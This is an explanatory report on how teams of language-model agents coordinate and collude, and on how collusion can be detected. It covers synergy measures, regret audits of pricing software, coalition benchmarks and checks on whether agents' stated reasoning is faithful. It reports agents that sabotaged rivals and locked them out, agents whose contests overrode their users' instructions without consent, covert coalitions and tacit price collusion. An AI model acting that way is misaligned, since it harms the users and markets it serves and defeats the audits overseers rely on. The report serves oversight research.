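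A much larger division of labour arose in July 2026 without anyone planning it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of them on to others.

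Agents can divide a search fairly easily, because one agent's mistake does not spoil another's work. To test a harder case, Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game together for 12 hours. The researchers tracked how many of the agents' proposed changes made it into the shared code, and how much of the code in each agent's files came from others.

Groups of 80 agents running on the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and completed most of their changes. A high completion rate is poor evidence of teamwork by itself, since agents can reach it by avoiding each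 other. Telling the agents which teams to form, or putting one of them in charge, made little difference, and all the resulting games were bad.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave three agents incompatible instructions to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Agents on every model began to sabotage their rivals' work. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of the 120 runs per model ended either with one agent locking the others out or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, though sometimes only after a lockout. In several of these runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up their instructions. This prevented further conflict, but two of the three users did not get what they had asked for, and no user had agreed to the contest.

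### Identical choices without coordination

In an early version of the game-building experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started work at the same moment. Eighteen of them each created a branch, a separate working copy of the code, named "mvp-game-loop". They started together, so they could hardly have copied the name from each other, and if they had coordinated, they would have picked different names. Copies of one model with the same instructions tend to have the same idea, much as the groups in the naming game chose A when the whole alphabet was available.

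Agents also made similar choices in less constrained tasks. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half wrote either a program that simulates rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

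Such similarity can do as much damage as collusion. In one experiment, agents had to share a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they all began sending requests up to 30 times a second, each trying to get its own work done. In one run, their 2.4 million requests blocked nearly all of the work, and the system accepted only 117 jobs.

Agents that talk to each other can also agree too soon. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own that favoured the better one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The agents in the groups either kept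 their facts to themselves or did not press them once the others seemed to agree.

All of these agents were versions of Claude, and most had identical instructions. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and often run on different models. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation.

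## Can coordination be measured from behaviour alone?

Researchers can partly measure coordination from a record of what agents did, but the available tests can give high scores to agents that ignore each other and low scores to agents that collude. These tests are attractive because they don't require access to the agents' tables, prompts or notes, or interventions such as forcing a price cut or swapping a partner. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applies three of them to groups of language-model agents. All three use information theory, the mathematics of how much can be learned about one quantity from another.

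### Mutual information and its parts

The result of a fair coin toss carries one *bit* of information, the amount needed to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities. The *mutual information* between two quantities is the number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is the probability that the values $x$ and $y$ occur together, and $p(x)\,p(y)$ is what that probability would be if the two quantities were unrelated. Suppose a petrol station charges a high or a low price with equal probability, and its neighbour always charges the same. The neighbour's price then carries one bit of information about the station's price, whereas an unrelated price would carry none. Mutual information detects any kind of relationship, including nonlinear ones that ordinary correlation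 can miss.

When two agents influence an outcome, mutual information measures how much their actions reveal about it together, but not how that information is divided between them. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two letters. A reader needs both letters if one contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, but only one if both contain the same plain message.

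Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed splitting the total into four parts. *Redundancy* is information that each agent's action carries on its own, *synergy* is information that the actions carry only jointly, and each agent may also have *unique* information that the other lacks. With actions $X_1$ and $X_2$ and outcome $Y$, the parts add up as follows:

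$$\begin{aligned} I(X_1;Y) &= \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1\\ I(X_2;Y) &= \text{Red} + \text{Un}_2\\ I(X_1,X_2;Y) &= \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn} \end{aligned}$$

Suppose two agents each toss a fair coin, and the outcome is the exclusive-or of the two coins: 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Someone who sees only the first coin still has an even chance of guessing the outcome, so $I(X_1;Y)=0$, and the same is true of the second coin. Since none of the parts can be negative, redundancy and both unique parts must be zero. The two coins together determine the outcome, which carries one bit of information, so the whole bit is synergy.

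Now suppose the second agent always copies the first, and the outcome is the action they share. Each action alone provides one bit of information about the outcome, and both together still provide only one, so redundancy is one bit, and unique information and synergy are zero.

The equations alone settle these two cases. In most others they don't, because there are three equations and four unknowns. Subtracting the first two from the third gives

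$$\text{Syn} = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y) + \text{Red}$$

so anyone who wants to calculate synergy must first define redundancy. Williams and Beer take each possible outcome in turn, find the agent whose action says least about it, and average those smaller amounts over all outcomes.

### Three tests

To study a group over time, researchers test whether the agents' present actions, taken together, predict what the group does next better than the actions do separately. If so, the group shows emergence in the narrower, information-theoretic sense. This sense concerns prediction, whereas weak emergence concerns whether anyone can derive a pattern without simulating the group.

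Riedl calls the first test *emergence capacity*. It takes two agents $i$ and $j$, uses their actions in round $t$ as the sources, and uses the pair of actions $\ell$ rounds later as the outcome:

$$I\big(X_{i,t},X_{j,t};\,(X_{i,t+\ell},X_{j,t+\ell})\big) = \text{Un}_i + \text{Un}_j + \text{Red}_{ij} + \text{Syn}_{ij}$$

The group's score is the median of $\text{Syn}_{ij}$ over all pairs. In the main analysis $\ell$ is one round.

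The second test, the *practical criterion*, needs a variable $V$ that describes the whole group, such as the average price in a market. It compares how well $V$ predicts its own future with how well the individual agents predict it:

$$S = I(V_t;V_{t+\ell}) - \big[\,I(X_{1,t};V_{t+\ell}) + \dots + I(X_{n,t};V_{t+\ell})\,\big]$$

*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020), which introduced this criterion, gives an example in which it works well. A row of switches takes new random settings every round, except that an even number of "on" switches is nearly always followed by another even number, and an odd number by another odd one. The current number predicts almost perfectly whether the next will be even, while no single switch helps to predict it, so the score is close to one bit.

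Rosas and colleagues proved that a positive score is enough to show emergence in their sense. A negative score is inconclusive, because when several agents share the same information, the formula subtracts it once for each of them. They also tested the criterion on the Game of Life, the grid of cells that Bedau used to illustrate weak emergence. They used the types of small moving or stable shapes on the grid as the group variable and got a score of 0.58.

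The third test looks at groups of three. Let $I_3$ be the information that three agents' current actions together carry about the future group variable, and let $I_2$ be the same quantity for two of them. The gain from the third agent is

$$G_3 = I_3 - \max\left(I_{2\{1,2\}},\, I_{2\{1,3\}},\, I_{2\{2,3\}}\right)$$

A high $I_3$ means the three agents' actions together provide a lot of information about where the group is heading. A positive $G_3$ means they provide more information than the actions of any two of the agents.

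### Ten agents guess a number

Riedl tried the tests on a game in which ten agents each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, see one another's guesses or find out how many others are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

Agents that all reason in the same way usually fail. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 247, and every agent starts at the middle of the range, 25. The total is 250, which is too high. The agents then all guess 12, 18, 21, 23 and finally 24, which gives a total of 240. That is too low, and no whole number remains between 24 and 25. They could succeed if seven guessed 25 and three guessed 24, but identical agents never split up like this.

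All ten agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The plain prompt gave them the rules, their own past guesses and advice to keep guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. What Riedl calls the theory-of-mind prompt kept the characters and added an instruction to consider what the other agents might guess. Riedl ran 200 groups with each prompt and found no significant difference in how often the groups hit the target.

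To apply the tests, Riedl measured each guess against an equal share of the target and sorted the results into a higher and a lower half. The group variable was the difference between the sum of the guesses and the target, sorted the same way.

To give the scores a baseline, Riedl built null models by shuffling the data. One method randomly reassigns the guesses in each round among the agents. The total for the round stays the same, but no agent keeps a consistent role. The other rearranges the order of the rounds in short blocks, which disrupts how one round leads to the next. A group's p-value is the share of shuffled versions that score at least as high as the real one. Riedl also computed a corrected score by subtracting the median shuffled score from the real score.

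On the practical criterion, the corrected scores were typically above zero with all three prompts. Emergence capacity was significant in 37 percent of individual groups with the plain prompt, 44 percent with the persona prompt and 18 percent with the theory-of-mind prompt. In the triplet test, by contrast, $I_3$ after correction was clearly positive only with the theory-of-mind prompt, and $G_3$ was around zero with that prompt, so pairs of agents already contained nearly all of the information. Agents were also more likely to guess consistently higher or lower with the persona prompt than with the plain prompt, and more likely still with the theory-of-mind prompt.

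Riedl concludes that a prompt can turn a collection of agents into a group that works toward a shared goal. But the theory-of-mind prompt told each agent to consider the others' roles and "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". Agents that complement each other after reading this are coordinating, but they are following the prompt, so their coordination is not emergent in the sense of arising without instruction. The plain groups are a better test of emergence, and their actions gave little information about where the group was heading.

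### Few significant groups, but a strong combined result

Riedl found that only about 3.5 percent of the 600 groups (about 21) had a p-value below 0.05 on the practical criterion. If no group had any synergy and the shuffled data were a fair comparison, about 5 percent (30 groups) should have had one by chance. Yet when he combined the p-values using Fisher's method, which calculates how often groups with no effect would produce such low values overall, the result was below $10^{-16}$ for each prompt.

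These two findings are compatible, because Fisher's method adds up small departures across groups. If every one of 200 groups had a p-value of 0.18, none would be significant, but the combined p-value would still be below $10^{-16}$. The combined result therefore shows that the groups as a whole differ from their shuffled versions. It doesn't show which groups are coordinating, so the test reveals very little about any particular group of agents.

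The pattern could come from a slight effect that is present in most groups but that single runs are too short to reveal, or from a slight flaw in the null model. Shuffling removes coordination, but it also removes regularities unrelated to coordination, such as each agent's guesses varying less as its range narrows. If this lowers the shuffled scores slightly in every group, combining the groups with Fisher's method will produce an extremely small p-value.

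Riedl's results with Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model make the second explanation hard to dismiss. With this model, 3.3 percent of groups were individually significant, almost the same share as with GPT-4.1, but the combined p-value was 1.000. If the null model is right, a combined value so close to 1 is as unusual as one close to 0. This suggests that most of the groups scored below their shuffled versions. The agents mostly swung together between guessing too high and too low, and such redundancy lowers a group's score on the criterion.

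Riedl tried to remove regularities that can arise without coordination. One method subtracts a straight-line trend from each agent's guesses, and another subtracts the guesses that a simple midpoint-searching program would make. When the data were sorted into three levels instead of two, the two methods gave opposite results for emergence capacity. After removing straight-line trends, the plain and persona groups passed and the theory-of-mind groups did not ($p = 0.991$). Against the simple program, only the theory-of-mind groups passed ($p = 0.025$). Riedl considers the second comparison stricter and trusts it more, which is reasonable, but that test gives no evidence of synergy in the plain groups.

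The corrected scores also lose the original criterion's guarantee, because the proof by Rosas and colleagues requires the uncorrected score to be positive, and a group can score higher than its shuffled versions without meeting that condition. The group variable has only two levels, so it can carry at most one bit about its own future, and no uncorrected score can exceed 1. One corrected score was 4.9, so the shuffled versions of that group must have scored about −3.9 or lower. The group's real score was at most slightly positive and may have been negative.

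Riedl repeated the game with four other models, using 100 groups for each prompt. The table gives the share of groups that hit the target and the combined p-values.

| Model | Success: plain | Success: persona | Success: theory of mind | Emergence capacity, combined p | Practical criterion, combined p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | below 0.001 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | below 0.001 | 0.015 |
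| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | below 0.001 | 0.662 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

All four models pass the combined test for emergence capacity, including the one that almost always failed at the game. The most successful model does not meet the practical criterion, although its corrected scores are above zero with the persona and theory-of-mind prompts. Neither test reliably shows which groups can solve the problem.

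Qwen3 agents often reasoned in circles when told that 8 was too low and 9 was too high, because they did not conclude that the other agents' guesses had changed. Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

### Synergy and success

It is hard to test whether synergy helps a group succeed, because a group that fails keeps playing and so has more time to develop synergy. Riedl therefore measured synergy and redundancy over the first ten rounds only, and adjusted for the 23 percent of GPT-4.1 groups that had already finished by then. Neither quantity predicted success by itself, but their interaction did (coefficient 0.24, $p = 0.014$), so synergy was more useful in groups with more redundancy.

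This makes sense in the guessing game. The ten agents must be similar enough to move the total in the right direction, but different enough to reach numbers that ten identical guesses cannot. But the evidence is thin. When Riedl tested whether the theory-of-mind prompt improved success by increasing synergy, the result just missed the usual significance threshold ($p = 0.053$). The measurements of synergy and redundancy are also not independent, because the formula for synergy includes redundancy.

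### Should claims of emergence rest on synergy?

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task. They object that AI researchers use "emergence" and "synergy" for many different things, from interactions inside a single model to teams that outperform their members, so nobody can compare the claims or properly dispute them. A common definition would let others check a claim and show it to be false.

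They grant that the full calculation is often impractical and that simpler measures are useful. But they argue that a simple measure can confuse agents that duplicate each other with agents that complement each other, while the decomposition at least shows which of the two a researcher has found. They also say that the decomposition describes behaviour and does not by itself reveal the mechanism. To learn the mechanism, researchers have to change something, such as a prompt or part of the model.

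The distinction between duplicating and complementing is useful, but it gives a narrow definition of emergence. Riedl and Rosas accept that perfectly synchronised parts can provide only redundancy. In the naming game, a group of language-model agents ended up using the same letter without being told to. Once every agent plays that letter in every round, the agents' choices carry no information, so the group has no synergy. Most people would still call the shared letter emergent, and it probably meets Bedau's definition.

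The definition also depends on how redundancy is defined, which is disputed. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition and find no consensus on which is best. For example, suppose a proposal passes only if two agents both vote for it, and each votes at random. The votes have 0.5 bits of synergy about the result under Williams and Beer's definition, but 0.31 bits under another definition that Riedl and Rosas work through for the same case.

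*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (Harder, Salge and Polani, 2012) gives a more damaging example. Two unrelated coins are tossed, and the outcome is the pair of results. Each coin carries one bit and the two together carry two, so intuitively each bit is unique to its coin. Williams and Beer's definition instead gives one bit of redundancy, because each coin provides the same amount of information about every outcome, even though the information is different. The formula for synergy then gives $2 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 1$ bit of synergy as well.

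Emergence capacity uses this kind of outcome, a pair of future actions. If two agents ignore each other and each usually repeats its own last action, the next pair is almost a copy of the current one, so the test will give close to one bit of synergy even though neither agent influences the other.

A good null model would reveal the mistake, for example one that shifts one agent's record in time against the other's. This keeps each agent's habits but breaks any link between the agents. Riedl describes a shuffle of this kind in the main text, but according to the appendix, the program rearranges the rounds for all agents together. With blocks of two rounds, this also breaks half of the steps between consecutive rounds in each agent's own record. For the two unrelated agents, the shuffled data would show only about 0.26 bits of synergy, so the real record would still look significant.

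Riedl also tried a second definition, which sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two agents' separate mutual informations. He calls it conservative because it tends to overstate redundancy. But with two agents, each bit added to redundancy also adds a bit to synergy, so the definition tends to overstate synergy too. Both definitions also give the same answer for the two unrelated coins, so their agreement is little reassurance here. Riedl and Rosas now advise researchers to check their results with a definition from a different family.

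No definition will satisfy everyone. One could require that unrelated coins have no redundancy in this example, but Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, proved that a general version of this requirement conflicts with Williams and Beer's axioms when there are three or more sources and no part may be negative. The disagreement may matter less in practice, since Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, report that different definitions tend to give qualitatively similar results.

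Short records also make estimates of mutual information too high on average, because even two fair coins tossed 20 times will nearly always show some accidental relationship. By the usual approximation, the excess is about 0.04 bits for two single coins but 0.32 bits for two pairs of coins, which have more combinations to fill with the same 20 observations. Emergence capacity compares pairs with pairs, so it is more prone to this error. The error mostly lowers the score on the practical criterion, because the formula subtracts ten inflated estimates and adds only one. Comparing with shuffled data removes much of this bias, if the shuffled data are otherwise a fair comparison.

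The practical criterion also depends on the group variable the researcher picks. In the row of switches, it detects synergy if the researcher tracks whether the number of "on" switches is even, but not if the researcher tracks the setting of the first switch, which is random every round. A market has many candidate variables, such as the average price, the lowest price or the gap between prices, and the theory includes no rule for choosing among them.

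Emergence capacity avoids this choice but covers only pairs of agents. If three agents each choose "yes" or "no" at random, and an outcome depends on whether the number of "yes" choices is odd, no pair of choices gives any information about the outcome, so the test misses the connection. The triplet test would detect it but would miss the same pattern among four agents. Including larger groups quickly becomes impractical because the full decomposition has 4 parts for two agents, 18 for three and 166 for four. Riedl and Rosas consider it intractable for six or more.

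### Two sellers that match prices

For collusion, the main difficulty is that sellers who match each other's prices duplicate information. Suppose two sellers always charge the same price and switch together between 1.70 and 1.85 every round, much like the Q-learners whose prices settled into two-step cycles. Both prices are above the competitive price of 1.47. Take the average price as the group variable. This round's average tells an observer exactly what the next will be, which is worth one bit. Either seller's price tells the observer the same thing, so the practical criterion gives

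$$S = 1 - (1 + 1) = -1$$

If $n$ sellers charge exactly the same price and that price carries $m$ bits of information about its own future, the score is $m - nm = -(n-1)m$. The score is never positive, and it falls as more sellers join the scheme.

Rosas and colleagues had the same problem with simulated birds. When the birds flew in a tight flock, its centre was easy to predict, but the score was negative because every bird's position helped to predict it. Sas and colleagues developed a correction that adds back redundancy the formula has subtracted too many times. For the two sellers, the correction adds one bit and brings the score to zero, which is still not a sign of synergy.

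The other two tests do no better. Emergence capacity is zero because the sellers are copies of each other. With a third matching seller, $I_3$ would be one bit, but the best pair would carry the same bit, so $G_3$ would be zero. If the sellers never change their price, all these quantities are zero, because a constant carries no information.

In a second example, two sellers ignore each other. Each charges 1.70 half the time and 1.85 the other half, but changes its price rarely and independently of the other. The average price can take three values, and since it seldom changes, the current average carries close to 1.5 bits of information about the next one. Each seller's price alone carries about 0.5 bits about the next average. The score is therefore about $1.5 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

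| Two sellers | Practical criterion | Emergence capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Always match, switching together every round | −1 | 0 |
| Always match and never change price | 0 | 0 |
| Ignore each other and rarely change price | about 0.5 | about 1 |

On both tests, the unrelated sellers score higher than the sellers that move in step. Shifting one record against the other would show that the positive scores are false, but the matching sellers' scores would still not be evidence of synergy.

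Looking for redundancy instead would not solve the problem, because two petrol stations that each pass on the same changes in the wholesale price would have one bit of it, just as the matching sellers do. Audits for collusion therefore have to measure something other than these two kinds of information.

Collusion can involve synergy in situations that the record seldom contains. Suppose both sellers charge the high price after a round in which their prices matched and the low price after a round in which they differed. If a researcher set both prices at random and recorded what the sellers charged next, neither price alone would predict it, but the two together would. This is the exclusive-or of the two coins with its outcomes swapped, and it has one bit of synergy. Without the researcher's intervention, the sellers always match, so the record contains no examples of what they do after their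 prices differ.

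## How can collusion be told from innocent similarity?

Two sellers may charge the same high price because they are colluding, because they run on copies of the same model, or because their costs have risen together. Researchers can't tell these cases apart by applying tests for synergy to a record of prices alone. They have a better chance if they can also rerun the agents, estimate how much profit each one gave up, read its messages and reasoning, or examine the model's internals.

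### Running the agents apart

The basic control is to run the same agents with no contact between them. Suppose two agents in a shared market charge the same price, to the cent, in 80 percent of rounds. A researcher then puts agents with the same model, prompt and costs into separate markets and compares their prices. If those prices match in 75 percent of rounds, nearly all of the similarity comes from the agents' shared model, prompt and costs rather than from contact between them.

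A seller in an unlinked run still needs a rival, so the researcher can give it a recording of a rival's prices from another run. The seller then sees realistic prices but cannot influence them. Each seller needs a different recording, because two sellers that follow the same recording would match for that reason alone. Costs and demand should change in the same way in linked and unlinked runs, so that sellers in both have the same innocent reasons to move their prices together.

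If agents behave differently when they are linked than when they are not, they are influencing each other. But sellers that compete hard influence each other too, so the researcher also has to check whether the agents gain at someone else's expense.

Finding no price gap between linked and unlinked sellers doesn't rule out collusion either. A seller may keep its price high because it expects any rival to match a cut, and it would do the same against a recording of a rival's prices. If all copies of a model share this expectation, linked and unlinked sellers will charge the same high price. A deviation test would show whether rivals do match a cut.

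### Auditing one seller's records

A competition authority can't rerun a real market, but Calvano and colleagues suggest that it could test a firm's pricing software in a simulated one. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, object that software can behave differently in a test, as Volkswagen's did in emissions tests. They add that a simulation covers only a small part of what the software will encounter. Instead, they propose auditing the data the software records in use. The auditor examines one seller at a time and doesn't need its rivals' records.

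They measure *regret*, the extra profit a seller could have made by charging different prices while everything else in each round stayed the same. Let $x_t(p)$ be the quantity the seller would have sold in round $t$ at price $p$, and $c$ its cost per unit, so that its profit is $u_t(p)=(p-c)\,x_t(p)$. If it actually charged $p_t$, its *calibrated regret* over $T$ rounds is

$$R = \max_{\sigma}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,u_t(\sigma(p_t)) - u_t(p_t)\,\big]$$

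Here $\sigma$ is a rule for replacing prices, such as "whenever you charged 1.90, charge 1.70 instead". The auditor looks for the most profitable rule. A weaker measure, *external regret*, compares the seller's profit only with what it would have earned by charging the same price in every round.

In the market studied by Calvano and colleagues, a seller at the cartel price of 1.925 earns 0.3375 per round and could earn 0.4117 by undercutting, so its regret is the difference, 0.074. This calculation leaves out any punishment in later rounds, so a seller that keeps its price up for fear of a price war has high regret, while a seller that competes as hard as it can has none.

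Calibrated regret can also be zero when competitors' prices move together because they respond to the same information. For example, hotels in a business district may all raise their prices on weekdays, when demand is higher. If each hotel charges the best price it can given that day's demand, its regret is zero even though the prices rise and fall together. Hartline and his co-authors argue that no reasonable definition of collusion could forbid such correlation.

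One of their examples shows why external regret is too weak. Each buyer values each of two products at a random amount between 0 and 1 and buys the one with the larger surplus of value over price, or nothing if neither has a surplus. Seller A has a cost of 0.1 and can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges these buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the price that seller B always charges. Without private information, A's competitive price would be about 0.50. The table shows A's average profit per buyer, calculated from these assumptions.

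| Seller A's prices | From low-value buyers | From other buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.66, as charged | 0.020 | 0.158 | 0.178 |
| 0.52 for everyone, the best single price | 0 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| 0.30 and 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.171 | 0.191 |
| 0.30 and 0.52, the best replacement for 0.66 | 0.020 | 0.177 | 0.197 |

A earned slightly more than it would have by charging any single price throughout, so its external regret is slightly negative and it would pass an audit based on that measure. But its calibrated regret is 0.019, or 11 percent of its profit, because it could have undercut B whenever it charged 0.66.

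If all sellers' calibrated regret shrinks to zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller would gain by switching from the price it has just chosen. Bichler and colleagues cite a proof that in such an equilibrium, sellers of identical goods each earn at most the margin of a single price step. External regret, the weaker measure, does not guarantee such low margins. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) construct a market in which both sellers' external regret shrinks to zero and neither has private information, yet both charge too much in a constant fraction of rounds.

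A market can be uncompetitive even if one seller passes a regret audit. Arunachaleswaran and co-authors showed that a rival can lead a seller with vanishing calibrated regret to charge high prices. The rival then has high regret and would fail an audit itself.

### How the audit works, and where it fails

To calculate regret, the auditor needs to know what the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. The original audit estimates this from random variation in the seller's prices. For each round, the seller hands over its price, its sales and the probability its software gave each possible price. If the software had a one in ten chance of charging 1.70, the auditor counts each sale at that price ten times, which gives the right total on average. The auditor then calculates regret for every cost the seller could plausibly have and keeps the lowest result. The seller passes if this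 is below a set threshold.

The method works only if the software sometimes tries every price, but sellers may have harmless reasons to avoid some prices, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00. For each untried price, the 2025 version therefore assumes the highest sales that fit the data, which is the assumption least favourable to the seller. Since raising a price never increases sales, sales at an untried price can't exceed those at the nearest lower price the seller did try. The seller passes if its regret is low even under this assumption.

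This puts the burden of proof on the seller. A seller that always charges the same price gives almost no evidence of how other prices would have done, so it would fail the test even if its price were competitive. Many of the simulated sellers described earlier stopped changing their prices and would have to experiment again to pass.

A more serious problem is that the auditor may not know the seller's cost. When Hartline and colleagues audited Q-learners that had settled on high prices, the learners failed the audit if the auditor knew their cost closely, but passed if the range of allowed costs extended far above the true one. Under the demand formula, two sellers that have a cost of 1 and charge the cartel price of 1.925 behave exactly like competing sellers with a cost of 1.53, so an auditor who accepts 1.53 as plausible would pass a full cartel. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating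 what costs are reasonable in the industry, and requiring pricing software from outside suppliers to log the cost it was set up with.

The audit can also fail sellers that aren't colluding. Lee's GPT-5 nano sellers, which lost many customers by overpricing, would have high regret. So would Wu and Zeevi's oblivious sellers when they end near the cartel price. Hartline and his co-authors accept this because a firm has no good business reason to use software that doesn't optimise. That may be fair as a rule for firms, but an auditor still can't tell collusion from incompetence by regret alone.

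The audit's result applies to a particular record rather than to the software. A seller who tosses a coin to choose between a colluding program and an honest one will pass if the coin picks the honest one. A guarantee about the software would not be a good substitute, because programs with such guarantees can still keep prices high. In one of Bichler and colleagues' markets, two copies of a standard learning program called UCB stayed near the top of the price range, although UCB provably has vanishing regret in a market whose conditions don't change. The audit also needs so much data that Hartline and his co-authors recommend it mainly for online markets with frequent sales.

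### What a coalition costs its team

Detecting collusion among agents that are supposed to work together requires a different measure. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives teams of language-model agents tasks stated as optimisation problems. Each agent makes some of the choices, each from a limited set of options, and a formula gives the team's score $F(x)$ for every combination of choices $x$. In one task, agents acting for software engineers exchange messages, then each claims at most one piece of work. The score rises with the number and urgency of the pieces claimed, and falls with every duplicate claim and with the effort the work takes, which depends on each engineer's skills.

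The team's *overall regret* is $F(x^*) - F(\tilde{x})$, where $\tilde{x}$ is what the agents chose and $x^*$ is the best combination. Since the formula covers every combination, the researchers can calculate the result of a different choice without running the agents again. An agent's *individual regret* is how much its own share of the score would have risen if it alone had chosen differently. The *coalition advantage* is the average individual regret among the other agents minus the average within the coalition. If coalition members could each have gained 1 more point and the others 4, the advantage is 3.

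Low regret is suspicious in a team because a coalition gains immediately by taking the easy work and leaving the rest to others. A colluding seller, by contrast, has high regret because it passes up the profit from undercutting.

A coalition can covertly gain an advantage without hurting the team's score. In a hospital scheduling task, Nakamura and colleagues told some agents to do this. When the coalition included the agent that distributes supplies, overall regret stayed at the level of honest teams (0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1), while the coalition usually did better than the rest. When they told such coalitions to sabotage the team instead, overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30. A manager who watched only overall regret would notice the sabotage but miss the covert coalition.

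The main experiment tested whether agents collude without being told to. The researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel and described it no differently from the public one. For comparison, they ran the same tasks with the same prompts but no private channel. This comparison resembles the unlinked-run control, except that its agents can still talk to each other in public. The researchers tested 19 models, with ten versions of the task for each.

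The evidence is weak for the claim in the paper's summary that most models showed a propensity to collude. The coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, but 19 coin tosses would give at least 11 heads about one time in three. The average rise was 0.31 (95 percent confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so the private channel may have had no effect on what the agents did. For GPT-4.1-mini, the researchers ran 50 versions of the task and found a rise of 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They had picked this model because it stood out in the first test, and they call the result exploratory.

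The private channel had a clearer effect on what the agents wrote. Another language model rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5, and its ratings rose by 0.51 on average. That is a small change on a scale where 1 means very weak hints and 2 can mean normal cooperation. In an example message from the paper, one agent tells another which task it is claiming and suggests that they "avoid duplicates", as a good teammate would. The agents with a private channel also had more room to talk, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this from the effect of secrecy. Giving the two agents a second public channel instead of a private one would help separate the two effects.

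When the researchers told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, the coalition advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models. But some agents colluded only "on paper", planning to favour each other and then choosing something else. Agents running on Kimi K2 gained little even when they chose first and better tasks were still available. Someone who read only their messages would have overestimated the harm.

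All of these measures require a formula for the team's goal and a list of suspected members. In a workplace, the goal is hard to write as a formula, and the investigator is usually trying to find out who the members are. Each task also consists of a single decision, so the tasks don't cover coalitions that build up over time.

### Messages and stated reasoning

Messages can prove collusion when agents openly agree on something, as Anthropic's sellers did when they set minimum prices. A lack of such messages is much weaker evidence of innocence, because agents can collude tacitly without messages and may also be able to hide communication in text that looks ordinary.

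Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a regulator might look there for signs of collusion. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested whether this reasoning matches what the agents do. They had nine models set prices for 300 rounds in Calvano and colleagues' two-seller market, and had eight of those models do the same in a three-seller version. All the sellers in each market were copies of the same model.

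For two sellers, they had another language model list every claim about cause and effect in the reasoning, such as "my competitor's price affects my profit", and kept the claims that appeared in at least five rounds. They then looked for the same relationships in the recorded prices, sales and profits, mainly by testing whether past values of one quantity improved predictions of another. *Structural faithfulness* measures how well the two sets of relationships agree, where 1 is complete agreement.

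They also compared the intentions expressed in the agents' reasoning with those implied by their prices. They used keywords to label each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral. They labelled each price competitive if it was below the rival's previous price, cooperative if it was above, and neutral if the two were about equal. The *intent gap* measures how much the mix of labels differs between reasoning and prices, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1.

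| Model | Profit gain, two sellers | Profit gain, three sellers | Structural faithfulness, two sellers | Intent gap, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −0.68 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
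| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | not tested | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −0.59 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

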